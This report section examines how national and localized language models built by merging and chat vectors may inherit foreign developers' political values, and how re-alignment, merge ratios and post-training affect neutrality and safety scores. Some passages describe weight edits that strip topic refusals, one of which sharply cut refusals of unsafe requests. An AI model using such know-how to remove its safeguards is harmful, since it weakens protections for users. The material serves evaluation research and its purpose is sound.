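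A teacher is therefore a plausible second route for foreign values, possibly even when the team includes no political prompts. In earlier experiments, smaller models moved towards a teacher's political opinions after training only on its answers to mathematics questions. Distillation on token probabilities gives the student more information about the teacher than those written answers did.

Several factors could make the effect weaker in v4.8. The prompts came from AI Singapore's own collection in Southeast Asian languages and English, the fine-tuning examples could counteract the effect, and the distillation runs were short, at 12 and 24 hours. The size of the effect is unknown without a test. It would also be harder to undo than a merge, because the team would have to repeat the training to reduce the teacher's influence, whereas it could redo a merge with a lower coefficient in minutes.

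SEA-LION v3 was also trained on text from foreign models. Its second round of fine-tuning used about 7.3 million examples, including 5 million that Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generated in Southeast Asian languages. Typhoon2-R1 was trained on R1's answers before it was merged with DeepSeek's model. In all three cases, foreign models influenced the localized one during training as well as through merged weights, so an auditor who found a foreign framing in the finished model could not assume the merge caused it.

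*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) notes that the card for one of NVIDIA's models lists post-training data generated with Chinese developers' models, and that NVIDIA tested for unwanted bias only in English. If the same is true of Nemotron 3 Ultra, SEA-LION v4.8 could have picked up habits from Chinese models through this American teacher model, in languages where NVIDIA did not test for bias.

### Whether TAIDE used a chat vector

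Taiwan's TAIDE project seems the most likely to have used a chat vector, because at least three of the eight researchers who introduced the method also worked on the project. TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* lists Tzong-Han Tsai as a team member and Hung-yi Lee as an early participant. The third is Shih-Cheng Huang, another TAIDE member.

The timeline lists releases built on Llama 2 and Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in February 2025 and Gemma 3 in August 2025. An updated Gemma version followed in February 2026, with additional training on Taiwanese culture, geography, history and social life. The timeline does not mention a chat vector for any of these releases.

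Descriptions of the 2024 TAIDE models point to ordinary training. Li's *TAIDE*, an engineer's summary of the project, states that the team added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words to the vocabulary and trained the Llama 3 version on 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Featherless AI's *Llama3 TAIDE LX 8B Chat Alpha1* (2024), a hosting company's summary, lists the steps as continued pretraining and instruction tuning.

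TAIDE finished training and basic testing of its Llama 3 model within four days of Meta's announcement, and Yang reported that the council presented the model as "embedded with Taiwanese cultural values". Li gives the training time as 2,336 hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors. If all 72 of the project's processors were H100s, that would take about 32 hours, so the team could have met the schedule without merging.

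TAIDE may also have used chat vectors. Slides it presented in 2024 list Llama 2 and Mistral 7B alongside their developers' chat models, the pairs needed to calculate a chat vector. They also list "Taiwan value alignment" as an aim. The slides don't include the purpose of the chat models, which the team could equally have used as starting points, for comparison or to generate training data.

Lecture slides on model merging from National Taiwan University include an example of weight arithmetic on TAIDE-LX, the Llama 2 version, credited to Pin-Zu Li, another inventor of the chat vector. The original model explains that a certain word is a racial slur. After a task vector is subtracted, the model describes the word as a type of character in Japanese comics and games, and makes up examples. This is another case where removing a behaviour also removed knowledge. It shows that people close to TAIDE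 experimented with weight arithmetic, but not how TAIDE made its released models.

TAIDE's documents therefore do not establish that any release contains a chat vector. The weights could provide better evidence, since TAIDE has released its Llama 2 model for download. Let T be the released model's weights minus those of Llama 2's pretrained checkpoint, and let C be Meta's chat vector, both excluding the layers that the new vocabulary changed. The ratio (T · C) / (C · C) estimates how much of C is in the model. It would be near 0 if TAIDE did only its own training and that training was roughly orthogonal to C, and near 1 if the team had added the whole vector. A model trained from Meta's chat checkpoint could also score near 1, so a high ratio would show that Meta's post-training is present but not how it got there.

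The project has published two test sets, with 500 and 140 entries. It lists its models' main uses as writing emails and articles, summarizing, and translating between Chinese and English. The timeline includes no results for political questions, even though the council started the project partly to counter bias in international models.

### Merges by other developers

A national developer does not control what happens to its model after release. The Hugging Face model card for *Llama 3.1 TAIDE R1 8B Chat* describes a merge of TAIDE's Llama 3.1 model with DeepSeek's R1 distillation of the same size, using Meta's instruct checkpoint as the base. The merged model keeps TAIDE's name and vocabulary, and users downloaded it 682 times in one month.

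One of the merged model's sample answers explains, in Traditional Chinese, why milk tea from a breakfast shop might upset someone's stomach. The answer reads like a Taiwanese assistant's, which calls for caution because users can't infer from local vocabulary and subject matter how the model would describe Taiwan's status. Asking TAIDE's model and the merged model Ko's ten questions about Taiwan's status, in both languages, would be a quick way to check whether the merge brought in DeepSeek's framing along with its reasoning.

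Another Taiwanese model, Llama3-Taiwan-70B, has a variant that uses the chat vector method to improve instruction following. The performance and case study sections of its Hugging Face card contain only the word "TODO", so even the gain in skill is undocumented.

The developer hon9kon9ize built a four-billion-parameter Cantonese model from Gemma 3 by combining continued pretraining, fine-tuning and merging. Featherless AI's *Gemma3 4B ChatVector SFT from IT and IT* (2026) states that the model understands Cantonese phrases and cultural contexts better than the original. The model's name suggests that the developer used a chat vector, fine-tuned from Google's instruct checkpoint and merged with that checkpoint. If so, Google's post-training was added in several ways, and its effect could be stronger than in the original.

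Some merges combine versions of the same model instead of adding a foreign chat model, so they bring in no additional foreign post-training. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the developers of SeaLLM 3 trained separate versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2 for individual Southeast Asian languages, then merged them. Branch-and-Merge did something similar with copies of a Bulgarian model.

For Sailor 2, another Southeast Asian model, developers enlarged Qwen 2.5, for example from seven to eight billion weights, so that training on new languages would be less likely to damage its English and Chinese. This is an alternative to repairing the damage with a merge, but it requires training the enlarged model, which took 500 billion tokens.

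### What the developers tested

None of the reports examined compares political answers, topic refusals or value defaults before and after a merge. Most of these teams aimed to improve language and reasoning, and they reported tests suited to that purpose. The lack of value tests is therefore not evidence of whether merging changed the models' values.

| Model | Foreign model | Merged in | Skills tested | Scores before and after the merge | Political or value test before and after |
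|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2-R1-70B | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek's R1 distillation | Thai and English, instructions, conversation, mathematics, code | Yes | None found |
| SEA-LION v3, Llama version | Llama 3.1 | Meta's instruct checkpoint, other Llama chat models | Regional languages, English, instructions, conversation | Yes, for each merge | None found |
| SEA-LION v3, Gemma version | Gemma 2 | Google's instruct checkpoint, FuseChat | Same as the Llama version | Yes, for each merge | None found |
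| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA's chat models | Seven regional languages, including culture and recognition of unsafe text | No, only against NVIDIA's originals | None found |
| TAIDE's own releases | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Gemma 3 | Not established | Two published test sets | Not applicable unless TAIDE merged | None found |
| Llama 3.1 TAIDE R1 8B | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek's R1 distillation | Sample answers | None found | None found |
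| Llama3-Taiwan-70B variant | Llama 3 | Chat vector | None reported | No | None found |
| Cantonese model | Gemma 3 | Probably Google's instruct checkpoint and a chat vector | Cantonese | None found | None found |

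## Tests of whether re-aligned values survive a merge

A team can test whether a merge undoes a re-alignment by asking its model the same contested questions just before and just after merging. The reports on released national models give no such results. *Thomson*, a company report published in August 2026, comes closer. It gives political scores for a Chinese chat model, a re-aligned version of it, and a finished model that the team made from the re-aligned version by further training and a merge.

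The company, Thomson Reuters, sells news and legal information and worked with Imperial College London. In *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, Silverman presents their method as one that governments could also use. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000 in computing, but the whole development cost about $40 million.

### Re-aligning Qwen

The team first re-aligned two of Alibaba's Qwen chat models, which have 397 billion and 35 billion weights, and called the results Snowdon. To re-align them, the team made a small edit to the weights and used preference training on answers that follow the Public AI Constitution, a published statement of values based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

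*What the Re-alignment Targets*, the model card for the small Snowdon model, describes the behaviour the team wanted to remove. On some politically sensitive subjects, models like Qwen refuse, deny documented facts or deflect with a stock phrase, but they candidly discuss comparable subjects elsewhere. The team's list of subjects for the weight edit had 866 entries, all relevant to Chinese politics, society and international relations. The re-alignment therefore targeted both topic refusals and political framing.

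The team measured the change with Perspective Bench, a set of 80 prompts on contested geopolitical topics. Five AI judges grade each answer, and the team converts the grades into a score from 0 to 100. Both models gained about 75 points. Before re-alignment, the small Qwen model scored near the bottom of the scale for critical analysis and including different perspectives.

### The checkpoint in the merge

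The team then gave the re-aligned models continued pretraining, which they call mid-training, on 200 billion tokens. About a third of the text came from the company's own documents, such as news, court decisions and regulations. Another third was synthetic text made from those documents, and the rest was general replay data. This training damaged the models' chat skills, so the team averaged each trained model with the checkpoint from before mid-training.

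That checkpoint is Snowdon rather than the original Qwen, judging by the order of the pipeline. The report's compute tables support this reading, since they describe each Snowdon model as the stage before the Thomson model of the same size. A little doubt remains because the report describes continued pretraining as starting from an "instruction-tuned (and later value-realigned) checkpoint", which may mean that some early experiments used Qwen before re-alignment.

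The difference matters because averaging keeps whatever the two models share. Snowdon and the model trained from it both contain the re-alignment, so the merge shrinks only the changes from continued pretraining. If that training had weakened the new values, the merge would have helped restore them. Averaging with the original Qwen would have diluted the new values. The Thomson models are therefore a test of a safer arrangement than the one most localizing teams have used, in which the donor still has the foreign developer's values.

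### How much of the donor to mix in

The team tried four learning rates, from 0.000002 to 0.00002, and four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 billion tokens. They merged each trained model with its starting point at ratios from 1:9 (one part trained model to nine parts starting point) to 10:0 (no merge). They then gave every merged model the same amount of post-training.

The runs varied up to 100-fold in training strength, defined as the learning rate multiplied by the number of tokens. Strong training followed by a merge that kept relatively little of the trained model did best on both professional and general skills, ahead of gentler training and of post-training the starting model without continued pretraining.

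This is good news for national projects that train on a lot of text. Most successful merges in localization followed training on a few billion tokens or less, and merging had failed to help some heavily retrained models. Here, merging recovered most of the lost general ability after far more training, at least in models that then went through more post-training.

The same result suggests a risk to values, which the team did not measure in these trials. Suppose a ministry re-aligns a foreign chat model, trains it heavily on local text, and then merges it with the foreign original at a ratio of 3:7 because that gives the best skill scores. Only 30 percent of the re-alignment remains in the weights. If the donor is unaltered, the settings that best recover skills may be among the worst for preserving the ministry's values.

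### Political neutrality and safety

The report compares the original, re-aligned and finished models on political neutrality and on a large set of adversarial safety prompts. The last row below covers the 450 politics prompts within that safety set. All scores are percentages, and higher is better:

| Test | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality, large model | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
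| Political neutrality, small model | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Adversarial safety, large model | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial safety, small model | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Politics prompts in the safety test, large model | 97.8 | 72.4 | 93.8 |

Neutrality rose at both steps and at both sizes. Both finished models scored above Snowdon, so the process as a whole kept the re-alignment that this test measures. If the merge had brought back much of Qwen's political behaviour and nothing afterwards had removed it, the finished models should have scored between Qwen and Snowdon.

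Re-alignment lowered the large model's safety score by 17 points on a test of 11,167 prompts, which include requests for harmful help, attempts to extract private information and questions that could lead the model to make things up. Its pass rate fell from 93.4 to 74.8 percent on prompts about harmful content and misuse, and from 94.7 to 65.2 percent on information reliability. The finished model regained most of this loss. The small model lost only 1.5 points and regained nearly all of them.

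The large models rank differently on the politics prompts than on the neutrality test. Qwen, which had the lowest neutrality score, did best, and the re-aligned model did worst. This may be because a model can pass some of these prompts by deflecting, while a model that engages with a provocative question has more ways to fail. The grading may also have affected the results, because GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, graded all the answers and the team did not check its judgements against human ones. A ministry that relied on the safety test alone might conclude that re-alignment had made its model worse at politics.

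From Snowdon to Thomson, the large model's safety scores moved back towards Qwen's. A merge that imported Qwen's behaviour could cause this, but such a merge should also have lowered neutrality, and neutrality rose. Later safety training is the more likely cause.

### What the scores leave open

After the merge, the team put the large model through two stages of preference training and two of reinforcement learning. Some of this training directly targeted values. The preference data included safety examples, and the first preference stage alone improved the team's combined measure of safety and values by 4.5 percent.

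The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model's political answers. Experts collected contested issues from more than 100 countries. For each issue, the team used the constitution to generate a policy, or list of rules for an answer, along with prompts designed to make the model break those rules. Under the policy for Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, the model must not argue for one side, use words such as "barbaric", or refuse just because the subject is sensitive. In one prompt, a user cites a professor who thinks the withdrawal proves that Turkey hates women, and asks for help arguing the same. An AI judge rewarded answers that followed the policy.

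This training probably explains much of the rise in neutrality from 85.3 to 97.3. The merge may have preserved Snowdon's neutrality, or may have lowered it before later training raised it again. The published neutrality scores don't show which happened, because they cover the three finished models and not the checkpoints before and after the merge. The report also gives no neutrality score for a merge with the original Qwen, the comparison that matters most to a team with an unaltered donor.

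The target of the re-alignment also limits what the result shows. Under the constitution, the model should give balanced answers, which American chat models often do by default. If a government instead trained its model to state an official position on a border, merging in many of the possible donors would tend to weaken that position, and a high neutrality score would be a sign of failure.

Thomson Reuters could settle the main question with checkpoints it should already have. It would ask the small model the same political questions after re-alignment, after continued pretraining, after the merge with Snowdon, and after an otherwise identical merge with Qwen. If the two merged models gave similar answers, the choice of donor would matter little. If only the merge with Qwen brought back stock phrases about Taiwan, Qwen would be the cause.

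Outsiders can run a rougher version of this test because the small model and the small Qwen model it comes from both have open weights, according to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-1.0-Small*. Anyone with the hardware could average the two at several ratios and see where the answers about China change. The neutrality test would be a poor choice because the small Qwen model already scores 78.5 on it, which leaves the merged model's score little room to fall. Questions like those in Perspective Bench would show a reversal much more clearly, because re-alignment moved the score on that benchmark by about 75 points.

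The team also has a broader test, with 1,219 policies on specific issues and 100 adversarial prompts for each. They generated the prompts once and reuse them unchanged, so a tester can compare two models prompt by prompt. The judges apply every clause of a policy, so a balanced answer can still fail by leaving out one required qualification. If the results differ slightly after a merge, a tester would need to check which clauses the model had started to miss.

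The English bias test of the Chichewa and Māori models also compared localized models before and after a merge, but it didn't include questions about politics or how to live.

### Re-aligning the donor first

A team can re-align the foreign chat model first, then use the re-aligned model both as the starting point for localization and as the donor in the merge, as the Thomson pipeline appears to do. To merge by addition, the team would subtract the foreign pretrained checkpoint from the re-aligned chat model to get a chat vector that already includes the new values. The Thomson experiments merged by averaging, so they don't test this method.

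The main attraction is the price. These are the computing costs of the large model, worked out from the report's tables in hours on NVIDIA's B200 processors:

| Stage | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Re-alignment | 210 |
| Continued pretraining | 36,337 |
| Two stages of preference training | 1,002 |
| Two stages of reinforcement learning | 50,504 |

The re-alignment cost about $1,100 at roughly $5 per GPU hour, the rate that the team's total implies. But the $1,100 seems to leave out most of the search for a good weight edit. For the small model, the table lists a single 15-minute trial, while the search ran 201 trials. If the large model needed as many trials, each as long as the one listed for it, its re-alignment took about 4,500 GPU hours, which is still only about 5 percent of the cost of everything that followed.

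Re-alignment can damage the donor, which is a bigger concern than the price. When the team used a simpler version of the weight edit on the small model, refusals of unsafe requests fell from 98.5 to 73.2 percent. Their own version achieved the same re-alignment and kept refusals at 97.8 percent. The large model's 17-point fall on the adversarial test suggests the protection worked less well at that size, or that plain unsafe requests are too easy a test.

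Skills can decline in areas the team doesn't monitor. The average score on the 18 benchmarks the team used to track general ability stayed within a point. But the large model's score on a test of long legal assignments fell from 70.6 to 56.3, and the share of claims in its legal research reports supported by the cited sources fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The small model improved slightly on the legal assignments, from 69.5 to 71.5, and its share of supported claims fell less, from 0.84 to 0.79. A model trained not to deflect may also become more willing to answer without evidence, which would fit the large model's poor results on information reliability.

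Further training repaired most of this. The finished large model scored 85.7 on the legal assignments and 0.83 on sourcing. A government that re-aligned a donor and merged it without that later training would be left with the damage, so it should test the donor on the tasks it cares about before merging. It should also check the donor's factual accuracy, since weakening the political signal in another Qwen model made it confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

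### Re-aligning after the merge

Training after the merge lets the localizing team make the final changes to the model's values. The finished Thomson models' neutrality scores are the best evidence that such training can work, but the team had also re-aligned the donor, so it is unclear how much the later training could have done alone.

Preference training takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Snowdon's preference stage took about 190 GPU hours, and the first preference stage after the merge took about 400. The first reinforcement learning stage, which included the rewards for political answers, took about 15,400, counting the processors that ran the AI judges. That stage had many other goals, so a run devoted to values could be much smaller. With either method, experts also have to spend time writing the policies and example answers.

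In the experiments with Republican and Democratic survey answers, a second round of supervised fine-tuning erased an earlier preference, while direct preference optimization left much of it in place. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning is the better way to remove a foreign developer's values. But the Thomson team dropped it as a separate stage because it quickly degraded general skills, even with broad training data. Using it after a merge could therefore remove the foreign values but also some of the skills the merge was meant to recover.

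Preference training has side effects too, but they were small here. The first stage after the merge lowered coding by 2.9 percent and writing by 3.3 percent, and raised multilingual ability by 9.1 percent. Preference training after the merge, using pairs of answers that clearly differ on the contested questions, is probably the better starting point for most governments. If the old answers persist, developers can add a small fine-tuning term to the preference training, as the Thomson team did.

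### Choosing another donor

Changing the donor takes almost no computing. Huang and colleagues tried two alternatives to Meta's chat model, and both worked about as well for conversation. The main work is comparing the candidate donors' answers to the team's contested questions.

The choice is limited to chat models that share the localized model's pretrained checkpoint, so a team with a model built on Qwen cannot count on using a Gemma chat model. Song and Zheng describe methods that could loosen this limit by reordering one network's hidden units to match another's. Even then, the two networks' internal activity can differ enough to spoil the merge unless a further step corrects it. One of the proofs they cite covers wide networks with only two layers, which are very different from modern language models.

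Popular models have several possible donors, but a smaller family may have only the developer's own. For a team that wants to remove topic refusals, "uncensored" community versions are the most tempting alternative and the riskiest. *What the Re-alignment Targets* includes one refusal-removal model for comparison, which refused only 1.5 percent of unsafe requests.

A team that hasn't started localizing can avoid the problem by choosing a different foreign model. On the Thomson neutrality test, Google's Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights scored 91.5, the same as the small Qwen model after re-alignment. Gemma averaged 70.7 on general skills, against 71.1 for the original Qwen, and 79.4 on multilingual tests, against 73.1. Neutrality scores also varied widely among Chinese models, from 91.0 for GLM-5.2 to 33.5 for Kimi K3 and 31.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These differences are much larger than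 the differences in skill, so a government that wants neutral answers could avoid a later re-alignment by testing models for a few days before the project starts.

### Lowering the coefficient

Giving the donor less weight in the merge is the easiest remedy to try, because the team can repeat the merge in minutes. Its success depends on how much skill the localized model already has, since half of Meta's chat vector was enough for Chinese-LLaMA only after fine-tuning.

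In the Thomson trials, by contrast, the best results for heavily trained models came from merges that kept more of the donor. A project with 200 billion tokens of local text may therefore have to choose between skills and values if its donor is unaltered. A project with lighter training and good fine-tuning data faces less of a trade-off.

Behaviour also doesn't change steadily with the coefficient, as the merged Chichewa models showed, so a team should test its contested questions at every setting it considers. This testing is most of the work in this remedy, particularly if native speakers have to grade the answers.

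### Merging only some layers

A merge can also use more of the donor's weights in some layers than in others. SCB 10X did this to protect Thai fluency, and it worked well. Protecting values this way requires knowing which layers encode them.

In the Snowdon experiments, the team plotted Qwen's internal activity for prompts about sensitive and neutral subjects. The two kinds of prompt were mixed together in the early layers but had separated by the middle of the network. If the rule for deflecting also sits in the middle or later layers, a team might avoid importing it by taking the early layers from the donor and keeping its own later ones. By the same reasoning, SCB 10X's recipe would have done a poor job of filtering out DeepSeek's political restrictions, because DeepSeek's model dominated all but the later layers.

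This is still a guess. The plots show where the model distinguishes the subjects, but the weights that turn that distinction into a refusal may be elsewhere. Leaving out layers could also lose the skills the team wants from the merge.

Finer selection may be possible in models like these two, which are mixtures of experts and send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The Snowdon edit targeted individual experts instead of whole layers, which suggests that a merge could also leave out particular experts. Finding them would need an automated search like Snowdon's, which scored every trial on both political answers and how far the model's general behaviour had drifted. For the small model, 201 trials at the listed length would take about 400 GPU hours. A search over merges could use the same two measurements, so a team would at least not choose its recipe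 by skill scores alone.

### Doing without the merge

A well-funded team may not need a foreign developer's chat vector to recover ordinary chat skills, because it can restore them through its own post-training. The SEA-LION v3 team's fine-tuning had already restored English instruction following before the team mixed Meta's chat model back in. The Bulgarian project combined two of its own fine-tuned models, and the result beat Meta's chat model on average in both Bulgarian and English.

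A team that starts from the foreign chat model, as Thomson Reuters did, inherits the foreign post-training whether or not it merges. To avoid that post-training, a team has to start from the pretrained checkpoint and teach every chat skill itself.

Cost is the main obstacle. The Thomson team notes that more post-training on general data could also have repaired the damage, but it would cost more the more a model had forgotten, and many institutions might not be able to afford it. Even with a merge, the team's preference and reinforcement learning stages took 59 percent of the large model's computing. The human work is harder to reduce. Experts wrote prompts, corrected answers and drew up grading criteria, and the evaluation alone needed more than 11,000 items.

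To save that labour, teams use other models to write and grade examples, which can reintroduce foreign values. The Thomson team had three open models rewrite answers to fit the constitution, and used open models as judges during training. SEA-LION v4.8 learned from an American teacher model. A written constitution limits what these models can introduce, because people can check the examples against it, but a judge model's standard of balance still affects which answers it rewards. A small team could have its own experts write and grade the examples on its most contested subjects, and use models for the rest.
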